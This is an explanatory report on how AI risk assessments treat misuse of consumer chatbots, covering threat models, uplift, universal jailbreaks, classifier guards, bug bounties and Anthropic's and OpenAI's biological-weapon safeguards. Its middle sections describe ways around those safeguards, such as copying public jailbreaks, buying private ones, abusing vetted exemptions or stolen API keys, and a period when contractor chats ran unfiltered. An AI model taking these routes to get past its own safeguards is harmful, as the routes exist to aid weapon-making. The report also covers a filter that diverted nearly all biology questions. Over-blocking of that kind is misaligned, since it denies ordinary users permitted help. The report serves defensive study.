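# How AI risk assessments treat misuse through consumer products

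## What an attacker with only the product can and cannot do

In an AI risk assessment, a developer, government body or research group sets out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and what might prevent it. Much of the content concerns misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. The products at issue include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

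Most of those people presumably want help with an email or an essay, but a few want to hurt or cheat someone. An assessor has to ask what those few can do with only an account on the website or app, where they can type, upload files and click. The answer varies a good deal by type of harm, because the product can produce a finished fake photograph, while someone making a weapon would still have almost all of the work left to do outside the chat.

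### Threat models

In security, a threat model is an account of who might attack, with what skill and access, what harm they could cause, and what steps they would take. For example, a man with no programming experience and a free chatbot account writes text messages in the style of a bank, in a language he does not speak, and sends them by hand to a few hundred numbers. This is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that "chatbots could help fraudsters". An assessor can check whether the product writes such messages when he asks, and whether a free translation website would have served him nearly as well. Changing one part of the model, such as having a program send a hundred thousand messages for him, changes both the danger and which safeguards are useful.

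*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the likelihood of malicious use depends not only on the model but also on the attacker's skills, resources and intentions, which are hard for outsiders to establish. It proposes gathering evidence in three stages. Testers first check plausibility, which means whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. They then measure performance, which means how well the system does it and how much better it is than the attacker's other means. Finally, investigators look for observed use, which means people doing it in the real world.

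These kinds of evidence can conflict about what an attacker with only the product can do. Plausibility tests often rely on red-teamers, who are paid to think like an adversary and may retrain the model or connect it to specialist software. A positive result shows that the capability exists somewhere in the model, but a teenager with a phone app may never reach it. Tests can also understate the risk. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company that tests on a small scale may gain false assurance, only for the public to discover what its testers missed. One unskilled attacker is weak, but hundreds of millions of users make many attempts, and some share what works.

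### Access and skill

Access is what the attacker can use, whether that is a chat window, a programming interface or the model file itself. It is separate from skill, which is what the attacker knows. The two often go together, since a person who sends requests to a model through code can usually write code. But an office intern may have a key to a programming interface and not know how to use it, and a gifted programmer may have only the free app.

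An attacker's skill can be of two kinds, computing skill and expertise in the field of the attack. Computing skill is the ability to write programs, run servers and handle model files, while expertise in the field might be knowledge of microbiology or of how banks detect fraud. People with identical accounts on the same chatbot can differ in both. The assessments use "novice" to mean a would-be attacker without expertise in the field of the attack. A skilled software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory is therefore a novice in biology, while a retired virologist who struggles with email is not. For cybercrime the two kinds of skill are nearly the same, because the field of the attack is computing. Each assessment also sets its own criteria for who counts as a novice, so two results about novices may not concern the same sort of people.

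An attacker also needs expertise to judge the model's answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether to prescribe a blood thinner to an elderly patient with several illnesses. Checking the reply takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor needs time and care to do it. They raise this as a difficulty in training models, but it is a greater problem for a novice attacker, who can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one. Model errors therefore give some protection against unskilled attackers, though this protection is unintended and shrinks as models become more reliable.

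### Four levels of access

Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of sharing a model on a seven-level scale, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change. Four of these levels matter most for misuse by outsiders.

The product interface is the website, app or built-in assistant through which ordinary users reach a model, with settings fixed by the provider. The developer API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model and control more of its settings. These include the system instructions, which come before the conversation and set out how the model should behave, and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra examples, which some providers let customers do through an API. The weights are the numbers a model has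 learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Level | What the user controls | What the provider still sees | What the provider can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product interface | Messages, uploads and the options in the menus; no hold on the provider's own system instructions or on the sampling settings; automation only where the product offers it | Messages, files and replies, along with the history of the account | A reply, a conversation or the account; the provider can also change the product for everyone at once |
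| Developer API | System instructions, the conversation history that goes with each request, some sampling settings, and automation: a program can send thousands of requests | Requests and replies under the developer's account, often without knowing who is at the keyboard | A request, the developer's whole organisation, or one end user if the developer passes on an identifier |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The same as with the API, plus the training examples | The training examples and all later requests | The training job, the finished model or the account |
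| Downloadable weights | Everything, including further training and the removal of safeguards | Nothing, once the model runs on the user's own hardware | Nothing after release, though websites that host copies can delete theirs |

The app and the API often run the same model, but the API also lets an attacker send many more requests and control the settings. How much this helps depends on the harm. It gives some extra flexibility to an attacker who wants a single forbidden answer. An attacker who wants ten thousand scam messages, each tailored to its recipient, depends almost entirely on the API, because generating that many by hand in the app would be impossible.

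At least one large provider is restricting fine-tuning through its API. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

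Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider no longer controls how they use it. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) notes that a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model avoids the restrictions and filters that a fine-tuning API may carry, though it adds that those filters may be easy to circumvent anyway. Not everyone can run such a model, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes between whether a developer has made a model available and whether a given person has the money, equipment and technical ability to use it. It estimates that buying the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large downloadable model, meant spending at least $200,000 on processors alone. Small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer.

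An attacker with only the product usually doesn't reach this level because they lack the skill or money, and because they don't try. Bengio and colleagues think that many users lack the ability or incentive to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that the concern is highly motivated people. They also consider deletion by hosting websites a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though it does little to stop determined ones. But they estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, a skilled attacker may fairly soon be able to get whatever a product withholds today, while an unskilled one has to wait until somebody packages it.

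### Uplift, jailbreaks and classifier guards

A homework tutor is a harmless way to illustrate the terms assessors use most. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot that offers algebra hints but should never give a full solution.

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other means available, such as web search. If pupils with textbooks and the web solve six problems out of ten, and similar pupils who also have a tutor solve eight, the tutor's uplift is two problems. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia entry on poisons provides very little uplift, even if a screenshot of its answer looks alarming, because the attacker could have read the entry without it.

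The choice of comparison can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. Bengio and colleagues discuss a concept closely related to uplift, the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights, which is the risk the release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. They warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a substantial increase. In the school example, a new tutor that beats last year's by half a problem looks like a trivial change, but after six years of such changes the pupils no longer do their own algebra.

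A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. Suppose a pupil finds a wording that gets the tutor to print a complete solution. If the same wording works for most of the algebra book, it is a universal jailbreak. The distinction matters a great deal for unskilled attackers because a wording is easy to copy. Finding it may take the first pupil a month and some insight into how chatbots behave, but other pupils can simply paste it. An unskilled attacker can therefore use someone else's jailbreak if it still works when it reaches him, though many do not. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most of the older methods, but people keep finding new ones. A single crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks against leading models.

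A classifier guard is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks those in a forbidden category. At the school, a second program would check every reply before it was shown and block any that contained a full solution. Its purpose would be to catch these replies even if a pupil had jailbroken the tutor. Like any filter, it would miss some solutions and block some legitimate replies, such as an answer key requested by a teacher. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, lists separate AI that detects attacks among the known defences, and also states that no current generative system is immune to misuse.

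### What people have done with the tools

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of real cases that is now dated but shaped the picture of the low-skilled attacker. It draws on 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, found through a manual search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. It sorts the cases by tactic and, where the report gave enough detail, by the goal of the people involved.

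In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited features available to any user. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research: a tool artists could use to spoil their pictures as training data, and a chatbot without the usual restrictions. The most common tactics involved human likeness, above all imitating a real person's voice or face. In about 27% of cases, the aim was to sway public opinion, in 21% to earn money from products or services, and in 18% to defraud. In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. Harassment accounted for about 6% of cases, most of it sexual images made without consent, and every target of those images was female.

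The study gives good support to the claim that misuse needed little technical skill. It gives weaker support to the narrower claim that attackers needed only a consumer product, because its search terms covered downloadable models such as Llama and Stable Diffusion as well as ChatGPT, and because a voice-cloning service is not a chatbot. Press reports are also a poor way to detect some kinds of attack. Newspapers cover deepfakes of politicians, but a jailbreak typed into a chat window may leave no trace outside the provider's records, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks might happen without publicity. The near absence of jailbreaks from their cases is therefore weak evidence of how often people tried them.

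Later work adds detail but not a better count. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. Participants in all five fields said AI helps both attackers and defenders. They said it increases the scale and speed of attacks and makes harmful content easier to produce. This testimony, from people who deal with the results, agrees with the earlier study about who can now take part. GAO cites an academic finding that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, by more than 95%.

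The larger change is in how severe the harm could be. The goals that Marchal and colleagues tabulated do not include weapons, and their low-skilled attackers mostly made fakes. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests are evidence of a possible capability but do not show whether anyone has used it. Evidence of actual use is stronger for cyberattacks, where AI companies have reported that criminals and state-linked groups use their tools. There is still no systematic data on how often most of these harms occur.

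### Where a provider can step in

A provider can interfere with misuse at several points, and these interventions differ in how much they burden everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes a "Misuse Chain": a person gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences while the victims seek redress. Its running example is pornographic deepfakes. An image generator can refuse to make sexual pictures, which removes the capability. Once a picture exists, a social network can recognise it and keep it from spreading. Afterwards, the person responsible can lose their account and, where the law allows, be prosecuted.

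Measures early in the chain tend to block legitimate uses along with misuse. A rule that bars a chatbot from writing anything about violence also stops novelists and literary scholars, a conflict Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. They prefer to act later where that is enough. Limits on the capability itself become easier to justify when the harm is severe, when later measures do not work well alone, or when the limit hardly affects legitimate users. A scam message still has to get past a phone company, a bank and the recipient's own suspicion, but nobody would want to rely on later measures to stop a new pathogen.

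A provider is in its strongest position against an attacker in the product interface at the start of the chain, where it can screen each message and reply. It can also use account-level enforcement, which means warnings, limits, bans or referrals based on what one account does over time. This enforcement applies at both ends of the chain, since a ban removes the capability and is also a penalty. Anderljung and Hazell count flagging users who consistently produce inappropriate content among the well-targeted limits, if the classification is reliable. A chatbot company can usually do little in the middle of the chain, because the picture or message has left its servers and it is then up to whoever runs the network carrying it to act.

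### Where the levels blur

Many people use a model through another company's app, such as a language course, a shop's help desk or a virtual companion. The user types and clicks, as in ChatGPT, but the app's developer writes the system instructions and sends the requests to the company that made the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person. Without identifiers, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, misuse by a few customers can lead to the developer's whole organisation losing access. Someone who has behaved suspiciously in one app may also go unrecognised in another.

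Other apps are built to cause harm. Solaiman and colleagues describe deepfake applications that put a simple interface on top of an image model. People have used them to make sexual images without consent, and minors have been among both the users and the victims. Marchal and colleagues found "undressing" sold as a service. One person with computing skill builds the app, and any number of people without that skill can use it by uploading a photograph. These users fit the description "product access, no skill" exactly. The safeguards in ChatGPT or Gemini don't affect them, because they are using a different product, whose owner makes money from the misuse. An assessment that covers a single developer's products will leave them out, which may be right as long as readers do not take its result for the total risk.

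Moving from the product to the API has also become easier. An API account requires registration and usually payment, and using it once required a little programming. A chatbot will now write the short program, explain where to put it and help correct the errors. Because this is ordinary, legitimate help, there is no reason for safeguards to block it. Solaiman and colleagues observe that good interfaces let people without a technical background complete technical tasks, and they point to similar interfaces for fine-tuning. Coding agents, which run programs as well as write them, make the move easier still. The need to register, pay and leave a trail therefore does more to keep an unskilled attacker out of the API than his inability to code. But he still lacks knowledge of the field, so even if he sends ten thousand requests about chemistry overnight, he cannot tell which replies are wrong.

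## Anthropic's safeguards against the non-expert weapon maker

In May 2025, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4 with new protections against people with a general scientific education who want help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), after a tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

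When Anthropic announced these protections for Opus 4, it said it did not yet know whether the model needed them, but preferred to develop and test them before it had to depend on them. By 2026, Anthropic had found that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, could probably give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons, which is the threshold for needing the safeguards, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's documentation. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that its best models are too weak to help a novice, and its case for safety depends on the safeguards.

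### An attacker who has to keep coming back

Anthropic's version of the novice is better educated than the word suggests. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) begins its summary of the threat model with a person or small group with a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an undergraduate degree in one of these subjects as an example of such a background.

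A non-expert would need weeks or months to make one of the weapons that most concern Anthropic. He would run into problems along the way, and Anthropic expects him to need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of questions spread over that time. Claude refuses such questions, so the non-expert needs a jailbreak. It has to be universal, because one that works for a single question would leave him stuck at the next. It also has to leave the answers accurate and detailed, because he lacks the knowledge to correct a bad one. Anthropic thinks he would most likely find such a jailbreak through an ordinary web search, after someone more skilled had made it public.

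In 2025 this was realistic for most chatbots. Anthropic writes that when it first made its commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. Its stated aim was to change that for its own models. It reads its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon, and it did not promise to close every path. It developed the threat model with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, but keeps the details internal, so outsiders cannot check why the experts settled on weeks to months.

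Anthropic considered six other ways to get lasting help from the model and rated each as less likely. It reviewed the list again in February 2026 and changed some of the wording.

| Route to lasting help | Anthropic's view in May 2025 | Anthropic's view in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | The likeliest route; such jailbreaks available on at most one day in five to ten | None known since May 2025 |
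| Find a private universal jailbreak | Unlikely | Plausible, but testers find few, and most of those weaken the answers |
| Get a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Abuse a trusted customer's exemption | Unlikely | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Steal the model's weights | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
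| Use a copy that another thief has made available | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ask innocent-looking questions that add up to help | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Except for stealing an API key, none of these routes depends on whether the attacker uses the Claude app or the developer API. An October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, put both under the same standard safeguards. By February 2026 the company was also sending identical test prompts to its own platform and to Claude as hosted by Amazon and Google, to check that they all blocked the same content. An unskilled attacker in this field therefore gains little by moving to the API, because he could automate his attempts there but would meet the same filter.

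### How each safeguard answers a step

The classifier guards operate when the attacker makes a request, so a jailbreak that keeps Claude from refusing still has to get past them. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations, guided by a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. In the 2024 plan, the output classifier updates its score as Claude generates the reply, so it can intervene before the reply is complete.

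A filter broad enough to catch a weapon maker will also catch vaccine researchers. Anthropic therefore offers trusted access, with looser safeguards for users whose identity or purpose it has checked. Staff manually check whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own systems. An attacker could exploit these exemptions by posing as a customer or stealing a customer's API key. But Anthropic reasons that the exemptions also leave few people with a reason to look for jailbreaks, since the filter covers a narrow set of topics and legitimate users can apply for an exemption.

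Anthropic aims its bug bounty at skilled people who find jailbreaks that novices would later copy. In May 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with better ones earning more. It calculated that a top jailbreak taking 50 hours to find would earn its discoverer $520 an hour. The bounty works only while Anthropic pays more than the alternatives, and the company says it watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere.

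Anthropic pays threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys, especially keys from organisations with exemptions.

To fix a reported jailbreak, Anthropic can use a language model to generate variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on the first half by date and measuring on the second. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. It also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%.

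Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. At that upper limit, an attacker could get help on 10 to 20 days of a 100-day project. This would be little use to someone who needs an answer on the day his work goes wrong, but it might be enough for someone who can save up his questions.

### How hard the filters were to beat

The main evidence comes from a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers. Anthropic set participants eight questions about chemical weapons and had their answers graded against a list of expected details. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.

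Anthropic's novice would not develop a jailbreak himself, but he might try to use one that others had made. Participants who already had seven answers still needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If the inventors of a jailbreak have to keep adjusting it for each new question, a person who copies it from a forum will probably struggle, and he has no grader to tell him when an answer is right.

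Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It compared the successful jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that testers use to measure capability. The helpful-only model scored higher on seven of the eight questions, for example 9.6 against 6.0 on the sixth. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher on the second question, 4.8 against 4.4, so Anthropic's description of the gap as "consistently much higher" is too strong. The company acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, which accounts for much of the difference. A trial of 24 novices gives Anthropic's argument some further support, since those with a jailbroken Claude planned no better than those with web search alone.

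In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent a total of more than 3,000 hours testing another version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the questions. The testing time averages under eight hours per invited tester, whereas nobody completed the later challenge in less than 33 hours. Some testers may have put in far more than the average, but the study is still better evidence about casual attempts than about determined ones.

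Anthropic itself lists several limits. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the tested ones and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, so they might be easier to beat. A real attacker's questions might get past the filter more easily than the test questions did. Attackers will also improve, since few chatbots had such filters in 2025 and people had little practice against them. A further limit, not on Anthropic's list, is that the public challenge was about chemistry, whereas Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could start a pandemic.

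In automated tests of the version meant for release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. On a set of attacks that had drawn substantial detail from an early version, the release version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The smaller classifiers were therefore no weaker against known attacks, though these tests can't measure how well they block new kinds.

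In October 2026, a new result made human hours a less reliable measure of difficulty. Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with that year's bounty hunters, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. This helps Anthropic find weaknesses before others do, but it also means that software can now supply a skill that only four participants in the public challenge had shown. Anthropic used its own models and computing power, so it is unclear how well an outsider could do the same. Someone with only a chat account could not, but in Anthropic's threat model he only needs somebody else to do it and post what they find.

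### Whether a short conversation is enough

Most of the argument so far depends on the attacker having to return to the model for weeks. But a non-expert might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this is, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

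Its reason for doing so is that a person with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from one short exchange. That is probably true, but it does not show that a short exchange is of little use. If the safeguards make sustained help scarce, an attacker would presumably use the short exchanges that remain available.

The assumption also covers both the number of questions and how they are spread over time. Someone can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, so patching a jailbreak within days protects against this attacker only if he can't know in advance what he will need to ask. If a handful of good answers would be enough, the more relevant number from the public challenge is the 339 participants who got past the filter once.

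There are good reasons to think Anthropic is mostly right, at least about 2025 models. Practical work runs into problems that nobody planned for, and a novice often can't tell that a plan is wrong until it fails. Even using Opus 4 without safeguards, every participant in one of Anthropic's planning trials made critical errors. The classifiers also apply to short conversations, so an attacker still needs a jailbreak, and most known jailbreaks make the answers worse. Anthropic claims, with less confidence, that this meaningfully reduces the risk.

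However, the assumption gets weaker as models improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes and anticipates more problems gives its user fewer reasons to come back. Anthropic lists a change in the length of access needed for uplift among the things that would make it revise the threat model. In February 2026, when its best model was considerably stronger than Opus 4, Anthropic repeated both the assumption and the doubt in nearly the same words.

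### What the measures leave out

The ASL-3 measures are deliberately narrow. Anthropic states that they do not address harms outside the CBRN field, defend against non-universal jailbreaks, or withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. The exclusion of such facts follows from the idea of uplift. Scams, harassment and sexual images fall outside the CBRN field, so Anthropic handles them with other measures, chiefly refusal training and the enforcement of its usage policy.

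Anthropic built the classifiers around particular kinds of CBRN weapon and accepts that its protection is lower against others. By February 2026 it had narrowed its analysis to chemical and biological weapons, on the grounds that knowledge speeds up their development much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to making radiological and nuclear weapons is getting the materials. Anthropic was working separately with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

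Some models don't have the classifiers. In February 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a fast and cheap model then in wide use, had only the lower tier of protections, which relies on refusal training and usage rules. Anthropic reasons that such a model could do little even for an attacker with full access to it. This reasoning depends on the capability tests being right, since a novice blocked by the classifiers on one model can switch to a model without them.

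Anthropic defines the harm as what advanced AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023. This fixed baseline makes the standard stricter than a moving one would, because it avoids the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, in which small, acceptable increases in risk add up.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

ASL-3 also leaves out cyberattacks. Anthropic added separate classifiers for them to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, and published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that get past those classifiers. Anthropic says developers and governments have had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It wrote the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme.

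The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. A score of zero here ends the assessment at CJS-0.
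- *Breadth* is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero.

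Assessors may raise the level afterwards, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The first two axes correspond to the requirements of the ASL-3 threat model, that a jailbreak should preserve the model's abilities and work across a field. The other two describe how easily people who could not have made a jailbreak can find it and use it, so an unskilled attacker is most dangerous when both are high. The capability axis is less suited to assessing this attacker. It gives the highest score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, and a lower score to those whose output an expert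 must check. That is sensible for cyberattacks, where experts do great damage. In biology, which the draft does not cover, the main fear has been that a model would raise novices to the level of experts.

### The safeguards in use

In February 2026, about nine months after the classifiers launched, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against them that had been publicly available. Its forecast had allowed for one to be available on 10–20% of days. Its threat intelligence firms had found none in private channels, though Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right ones. The maximum bounty had risen to $45,000, and the bounty program drew more than 100 active participants a month. The program and outside red-teaming had found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest.

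Anthropic took longer to fix these jailbreaks than it had hoped. None of them was public, so the delay did limited harm. But the 2025 forecast depended on quick fixes, and a slow fix would matter much more if an effective jailbreak spread.

Anthropic had also scaled back offline monitoring, which used slower, more powerful classifiers to check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks. This was one of four layers of defence in the 2024 plan, but by February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it because the results had not been useful enough to act on. The remaining methods mostly catch jailbreaks that somebody reports, posts or sells. They would miss an attacker who found his own jailbreak and told nobody, a route that Anthropic had just reclassified from "unlikely" to "plausible".

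Since 19 November 2025, large organisations have had to identify each employee who needs an exemption from the classifiers. Previously, one exemption covered the whole organisation. But one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for US government staff with Secret or Top Secret clearance, also runs without the classifiers on isolated networks. All other exemptions together covered a few hundred people.

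Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating applies both to the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It does not cover the total risk from a novice who tries several chatbots and uses the one with the weakest filter.

### Contractors without filters

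The February rating lasted only until Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what the company had found in the meantime. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and give feedback on the replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms could not have screened out even a novice attacker.

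Afterwards Anthropic had a Claude model read every message people had sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument again relies on the assumption that short conversations give little uplift.

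Anthropic now acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got lasting help by being hired by one of the vendors, a route not included among those it had published. It also acknowledges that its February analysis had not considered the vendors' platforms. It has changed the February rating from very low to low, and believes that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. The current rating is also low, according to a news report carried by Webull.

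Nearly all the evidence about these safeguards comes from Anthropic, which built them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report and argues that it should request one next time. He still gives Anthropic credit for disclosing problems it could have kept quiet.

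Some evidence suggests that people try to misuse Claude in this field. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven areas where the company stopped harmful activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, this included research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

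### Fable, Mythos and the vetted user

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with a much broader filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. The system passes blocked questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user gets that model's answer.

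This let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier, but it disadvantaged people with ordinary questions about their symptoms or their biology homework. It is a clear case of what Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and in the company's own tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but its announcement includes no red-teaming figures to compare with those of 2025.

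Professional biologists need the blocked material, so Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic kept this division between the public and vetted users in the next generation, releasing one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

Before the release, Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for a more advanced danger, that it could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. It concluded that the model could not. MCNAIR, in an outside review on LessWrong, observes that most of this judgement rests on exercises with human testers. The conclusion gives little reassurance about the novice, who wants a known weapon and to whom the lower threshold applies. The novice's best way to get an unfiltered answer may now be to pose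 as a biologist or steal a real one's credentials. In February, Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time and said its vetting would have to keep improving as it did so.

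## OpenAI's controls in ChatGPT and in the API

OpenAI runs one set of biological filters for both ChatGPT and its API, as Anthropic does for the Claude app and the Claude API. When the filters catch a ChatGPT user's request, OpenAI can close that user's account. Someone who reaches the same model through another company's app has no account with OpenAI, so OpenAI needs that company's help to keep them out.

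### The novice threshold

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The full definition is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards. The model's help must enable novices, defined as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023, so OpenAI's standard is a little stricter on this point.

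ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate a browser and run code for its user, was the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. But its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about marginal risks that add up.

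Every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, but all fell short of the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience, and that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and thousands of dollars, but the specialists worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

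OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 in August 2025, again without definitive evidence. In March 2026 it concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High, based on a randomised trial in which novices with access to several companies' models did not do significantly better at laboratory work than novices with only the internet. As a result, OpenAI also classified GPT-5.4 mini, whose biology scores are close to GPT-5's, as below High, though it still gave the model the full safety training. It did not reconsider the classification of its stronger models.

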